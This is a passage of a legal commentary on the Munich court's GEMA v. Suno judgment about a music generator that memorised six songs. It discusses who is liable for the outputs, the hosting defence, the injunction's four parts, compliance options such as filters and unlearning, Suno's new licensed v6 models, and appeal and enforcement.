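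Suno's lyrics filters, and when it installed them, therefore matter more under US law than under German law. It is also relevant under US law that GEMA's own staff and lawyers requested the six recordings. Suno argued that outputs requested by the rightholder's representatives cannot infringe. Even if that is correct, the recordings are evidence of what other users could have obtained with the same prompts. They are weaker evidence that other users did obtain such outputs, although GEMA had shown that people enter famous lyrics to make covers.

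Other parts of the two decisions could hurt Suno even if its outputs did not resemble existing songs. Alsup held that Anthropic had infringed copyright by downloading pirated books to build a permanent library, and doubted that a later lawful purpose could ever excuse such copying. Suno's stream-ripping is comparable, but differs in that anyone could play the songs on YouTube. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria was more lenient about pirated copies and considered them in light of the training they were used for. But he accepted in principle that a model can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if those works don't copy theirs. The plaintiffs lost on this point because they had presented no meaningful evidence. Alsup rejected the theory altogether.

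Chhabria's theory could easily apply to a music generator whose users make millions of songs a day. If US courts adopt it, a rightholder could defeat a fair-use defence without proving that the model memorised anything.

### The American case against Suno

A federal court in Massachusetts may be the first in the United States to decide whether Suno's training was fair use. Record companies sued Suno there in June 2024, and the case now covers 560 recordings. *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), from PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, reports that the labels sued over another 60,202 recordings in September 2026. Warner Music has settled, and Suno now trains on licensed music, according to Boisvert's *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (2026).

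PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 Suno asked the court to pause the second case until it had ruled on fair use in the first. The parties have until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could lead to that ruling, so it is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Suno has again admitted that it took training audio from YouTube with the download program YT-DLP, but it disputes the legal significance of the rolling cipher, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). The US ban on circumvention at issue applies to barriers that control access to a work, and Suno told the Munich court that the cipher controls only copying. The Massachusetts court may have to decide whether the cipher controls access and whether the flooding theory is valid.

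The US court's decision may still not settle the Munich chamber's main point, because the record companies own recordings, while GEMA sued over compositions. Under US law, the rights in a recording do not cover a new performance that merely sounds like it. The similar outputs on which the chamber based its view of fair use would therefore carry less weight in a case about recordings alone.

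## Who is responsible for the outputs and what the order requires

GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the prompts that produced the six recordings, so Suno argued that GEMA, as the user, had made any copies. On this view, a company that only provides software or infrastructure is not responsible for what its customers do with it (para. 98). Suno added that GEMA's deliberate and repeatedly refined input broke the link between it and any infringement. If this argument had succeeded, rightholders would have had to pursue individual users, even over songs that Suno's model had retained.

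### Who makes the copy

Each output leaves short-lived copies in Germany, on an edge server while the generator produces the recording and in the working memory of the user's device. Under German case law, the maker of a copy is whoever technically brings about its physical fixation. To identify that person, LG München I applied a criminal-law test based on who controlled the act (paras. 399–400).

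The chamber held that Suno, not the user, was responsible for the copies in the outputs. Suno had chosen the six songs as training data, designed the model's architecture and trained it, and was responsible for the resulting memorisation. GEMA's prompts triggered the copying but did not dictate the music, and a user does not become the maker of a copy just by triggering it.

Suno said it merely supplied equipment for private copying. The Bundesgerichtshof has treated the users of online radio recorders as the makers of their recordings, but the chamber replied that Suno's model is not a recording device. The distinction is sound if the model retained the songs. A radio recorder contains no copy of "Daddy Cool" until a station broadcasts the song and a user records it. GEMA's staff, however, supplied only lyrics and a style, and the tune came from Suno's model. If an appeal court found that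 the lyrics largely determined the music, that finding would weaken both the proof of memorisation and the case for holding Suno responsible.

The chamber reached the same result under the European Court of Justice's *Ocilion* decision (2023), which concerned a television recording service. Under that approach, the question is whether a company commercially gives an indefinite number of people access to copies of a work.

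Suno also relied on section 44a of the German Copyright Act, which permits some temporary copies if they have no economic significance of their own. It said the edge servers delete their copies within minutes. The chamber answered that these copies let users listen immediately, which helps Suno attract and keep customers (para. 405). That reason is very broad, since almost any temporary copy that speeds up a service has some commercial value. The chamber's stronger reason was that the exception covers temporary copies made for a lawful use, and Suno's outputs infringed copyright.

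### When the user supplies the melody

The chamber said that a provider might lose control over the copying if the user provokes the output, but it did not have to decide such a case. Suno's users can upload sample recordings, so the source of a tune will not always be the model. The chamber's reasoning suggests these answers:

| What the user does | Likely source of the melody | Who probably makes the copy |
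|---|---|---|
| Enters the lyrics, style and title of "Forever Young" | The model | Suno, as the chamber held |
| Uploads a recording of themselves singing all of "Forever Young" | The upload | The user |
| Uploads the verse of "Atemlos" and receives the verse and chorus | The upload for the verse, the model for the chorus | The user for the verse, Suno for the chorus |
| Knows the tune and asks for changes until the output matches it | Increasingly the user | Unclear |

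Typing in the notes should have the same legal effect as singing them, provided that the generator can follow written notes. Either way, a matching output would not show that the model had retained the song, because even a model that had never been trained on "Forever Young" could add a new accompaniment to a melody supplied by the user.

Suno might still be liable when the melody comes from the user. Its model does more than a tape recorder because it adds instruments and harmonies. Under *Ocilion*, a court could also give more weight to Suno's commercial role than to the source of the melody. The question has become more important since Suno released its version 6 models in September 2026. According to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*, users can now combine elements of several songs or build a new track around a sample.

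### Why the protection for hosting services failed

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that store information provided by their users. A video platform, for example, is generally not liable for an illegal upload it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly after finding out. Suno claimed this protection.

The chamber held that Article 6 does not cover a provider's own content (paras. 409–410). Suno's model had generated the recordings, and the prompts had not determined the music, so the recordings were Suno's information, not GEMA's. Article 6 also requires the provider's role to be neutral and passive, and Suno's was active. The chamber left open whether Article 6 can block an injunction.

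Suno also runs a music service where users can publish their recordings and listen to other users' recordings. This service is more like a hosting platform, but GEMA did not sue over it. Suno's position still differs from a video platform's because Suno's own model makes the recordings. The hosting defence would be more plausible for a tune that a user had uploaded.

### The claim GEMA lost

A work is "made available to the public" under German law if people can access it from a place and at a time of their choice, as they can with a song on Spotify. GEMA said that Suno had done this with the six songs, both by offering the model and through the outputs. The chamber rejected the claim because GEMA had not proved that users could reach the songs with every prompt. The chamber said that users do not get a song at a time of their choice if it takes up to 176 identical prompts (para. 316).

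This is more convincing for "Atemlos", with its 176 prompts, than for "Mambo No. 5", with four. The chamber did not distinguish between the songs, and the counts do not show how many prompts GEMA actually needed. If a share p of prompts produces the song, the number of prompts that gives a user a 95% chance of getting it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If one prompt in four works, a user needs 11 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and if only one in 176 works, the user needs 526. A free account allows ten recordings a day, or five prompts, so 11 prompts would take up to three days and 526 about three and a half months. A subscriber could enter 11 prompts in a few minutes, which is close to access on demand. GEMA might have won this claim for some of the songs if it had filed all its outputs.

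The chamber dismissed only the claim that Suno's outputs infringed the right of making available, although CMS reports in its case tracker that they did.

### Why the broader right still applied

GEMA had also relied on the general right of communication to the public. Making available is only one form of communication, and the German Act's list of forms is not exhaustive. The general right requires an act of communication and a public. The chamber found both elements in Suno's offer of the generator and in the six outputs.

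The court held that Suno communicates the songs by giving users access to a model that contains them, even if nobody requests them (para. 376). Anyone can register for free, so the potential audience is large. The audience is also new, because composers who allow their music on one website have not agreed to its use in an AI model.

Suno argued that it had neither played a central role nor acted deliberately. The European Court of Justice requires both when a company only helps others to communicate a work. The chamber considered these conditions unnecessary because Suno communicated the songs directly, but found that Suno met them anyway. Specialists had known about memorisation since the 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, and online tutorials showed people how to make covers with Suno. Because that study concerned language models, it is evidence that Suno should have known of the risk,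 but not that Suno knew its music model contained these six songs. The chamber did not require knowledge of the particular songs.

The two findings can be reconciled. A radio station that plays "Rasputin" communicates it to the public without making it available, because listeners cannot choose when to hear it. Similarly, a generator that produces the song only occasionally may reach a large public without offering it on demand. But one step in the chamber's reasoning is harder to reconcile with these findings. To show that possible access is enough, the chamber cited a treaty provision on making works available online, although it had just held that users could not access the songs at a time of their choice.

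The finding that the six outputs were communicated to the public is weaker. GEMA's staff and lawyers requested these recordings, and an unpublished output is accessible only through its own web address. The chamber counted everyone who could use the generator as the public, rather than only the people who could hear these recordings. That makes sense only if all users have access to the same songs in the model. Without memorisation, six unpublished recordings would be hard to describe as communication to the public, though they could still be unlawful copies.

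The lost claim made little practical difference, and the chamber ordered Suno to pay the full costs of the case.

### What the order forbids

The injunction covers all six works and has four parts:

| Part | What Suno must not do without GEMA's consent | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Copy the works to train a music model | United States |
| Storage | Store the works as parameters or other data structures in such a model | Germany |
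| Offering | Communicate the works to the public by offering such a model or an application that uses it | Germany |
| Outputs | Copy or communicate altered versions like the six recordings | Germany |

The court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months for each breach. The "250,000 euro penalty" in PPC Land's headline is this maximum, not a fine Suno already has to pay.

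The storage ban refers to versions 3.5 and 4. German courts also apply injunctions to later conduct that is essentially the same, so renumbering the model would not avoid the ban if it still contained the songs.

**Information and damages** are limited to "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Under German law, a co-author can claim payment only on behalf of all the co-authors, and GEMA had no agreement with Frank Mertens, who co-wrote the Alphaville songs. The damages claim therefore leaves out "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", two of the songs with the clearest musical matches, though it includes "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", where the evidence is weakest.

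Suno must disclose how often and to what extent it used the four works, and the revenue it earned from them. The disclosure must cover its conduct in Germany since 1 July 2023 and its training in the US, for which no start date is set. The chamber held that Suno had been at least negligent under German law, because anyone who uses protected works must check carefully whether they are allowed to.

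Damages will depend heavily on how they are calculated. Suno's annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Dividing $300 million equally among a hypothetical 10 million training recordings would give $30 a year per recording, or $120 a year for one recording of each of the four songs. German law also lets rightholders claim the licence fee that reasonable parties would have agreed, which could be far higher for world-famous hits.

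### What compliance would take

The order does not require Suno to destroy its models, and GEMA did not ask for that. Suno can comply by removing the songs, withdrawing the models from Germany or obtaining a licence, but some measures would satisfy only part of the order:

| Measure | Does it end unlawful storage in Germany? | Does it stop German users getting the songs? |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics filter | No | Partly |
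| Takedown procedure | No | Only after someone reports a recording |
| Moving the model to foreign servers | Yes | No |
| Moving the model and blocking users in Germany | Yes | Yes, if the block works |
| Training a new model without the songs | Yes, if it replaces the old one | Yes, apart from chance matches and uploads |
| Unlearning | Only if it removes the songs from the parameters | Yes, if it works for every prompt |
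| Licence from GEMA | Yes, because storage becomes lawful | No, but access becomes lawful |

**Filters and takedowns** act on the generator's inputs or outputs. Suno told the court that it filters exact lyrics and restricts artists' names and uploads. An exact-text filter may miss sound-alike lyrics of the kind that Roh and colleagues used. A takedown happens only after the generator has made the recording, and a rightholder is unlikely to discover a recording that the user never published.

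A good filter also makes the storage ban harder to enforce. GEMA would normally have to prove a breach, but the filter prevents it from repeating its test. Fewer copied outputs would reach users, but outsiders would have less evidence of whether the songs were still in the model.

**Moving servers out of Germany** would not be enough for Suno to comply, because the order also forbids offering the model to the German public. Suno told the court that it has already moved its model weights abroad, but it would still have to block German users or give them a different model. It could argue that the chamber's finding on communication to the public depended partly on the German edge servers (para. 375), but this argument would probably fail because a service can reach the German public from abroad.

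**Training a new model** is the most straightforward way to remove the songs, but it is expensive. Suno would have to exclude every version of Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" from the training data, including covers, users' uploads and old outputs that reproduce the song. Software that recognises cover versions could help to find the covers.

**Machine unlearning** aims to make an existing model behave as if it had never trained on certain items, by changing its parameters instead of fully retraining it. One method reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted song less likely, while continuing to train on other music to preserve the model's general abilities. It is hard to remove the melody of "Forever Young" without making the model worse at synth pop. Engineers also cannot simply delete the parameters that encode the melody, because nobody knows which ones they are.

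A model that no longer generates a song in response to its original lyrics may still have retained it. Unlearning might only have weakened the link between the lyrics and the melody, so that other prompts could still produce the melody. Suno would need to show that the melody was no more likely under the model after unlearning than under a second model trained without the song, using the comparison of probabilities described by Morris and colleagues. It could also train both models briefly on a few bars of the song. If only the first model then recovered the rest of the melody, it must have retained part of it.

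Testing only the outputs would require large samples. If none of 3,000 recordings contained the tune, it would probably appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 recordings, but only for the prompts tested. Because the chamber set no minimum probability, Suno could not be sure when unlearning had gone far enough.

A licence would avoid these technical problems. GEMA told the court it was willing to grant one, and the chamber mentioned licensing as a way for Suno to avoid the injunction (para. 543).

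### Suno's new models

Suno launched three version 6 models on 9 September 2026, less than six weeks after the judgment: v6, the less predictable v6-wild and the free v6-mini. It told MusicRadar that it had trained them from scratch and had not used the same data as before. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the training data were licensed Warner music and data from Suno's users, and that Suno had also used technical lessons and information about preferences from earlier models. Suno is adding music from BMG and from participating artists at the distributors Believe and TuneCore.

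Suno will retire its previous models as version 6 rolls out, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026) reports that Suno agreed to shut down its original model when it settled Warner's lawsuit in November 2025, so the retirement is not simply a response to the Munich judgment.

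The new training data should make it less likely that version 6 contains all six songs, but does not rule it out. Warner's German label first released "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", so Warner's catalogue may include recordings of them. A licence for those recordings would not automatically cover the compositions. The announced partners do not include GEMA, and launch reports name catalogues but not individual songs.

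The user data are another possible source. If one in a million outputs from the old models contained the tune of "Daddy Cool", those models would produce about 2,600 such recordings a year at seven million songs a day, the figure Holzmüller gave. If Suno trained version 6 on these recordings, the new model could learn the song from the old models' copies. Suno could prevent this by screening user data for known melodies.

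Licensing the training data can give the developer permission for what the model retains, but it does not prevent memorisation. Suno still blocks prompts that ask for a song like a known one, according to Axios. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG, and Believe* (2026) reports that Suno has also promised watermarking and fingerprinting, and has limited monthly downloads. Watermarks can show that a recording came from Suno, but not whether it copies a song. Audio fingerprints usually identify a particular recording, so they may miss an existing melody with a new singer and accompaniment.

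Retiring versions 3.5 and 4 does not cancel Suno's liability for past use or end the injunction.

### Appeal and enforcement

Suno was considering an appeal after the judgment, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public report that it has filed one or that GEMA has enforced the order. A losing party normally has one month to appeal after receiving the full written judgment, so the deadline has probably passed. If Suno did not appeal in time, the judgment is now final, and GEMA may then publish the operative part in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at Suno's expense.

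GEMA can enforce the order before an appeal ends if it provides security of €150,000 for each of the four parts of the injunction, or €600,000 in total. Enforcing only the storage ban would require €150,000. If GEMA enforced the judgment and a higher court later overturned it, GEMA would have to compensate the defendant for the resulting loss.

The ban on training in the United States is the hardest part to enforce. The chamber acknowledged that a state can enforce its judgments only on its own territory or with another state's consent (para. 129). A German court could fine Suno for a breach in the United States, but American courts generally do not collect fines owed to a foreign state. Germany could collect the fine from any assets Suno has there, though even the maximum for one breach is less than half a day of Suno's revenue. Repeated fines would put more pressure on the company, especially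 if it wants to keep its German subscribers.
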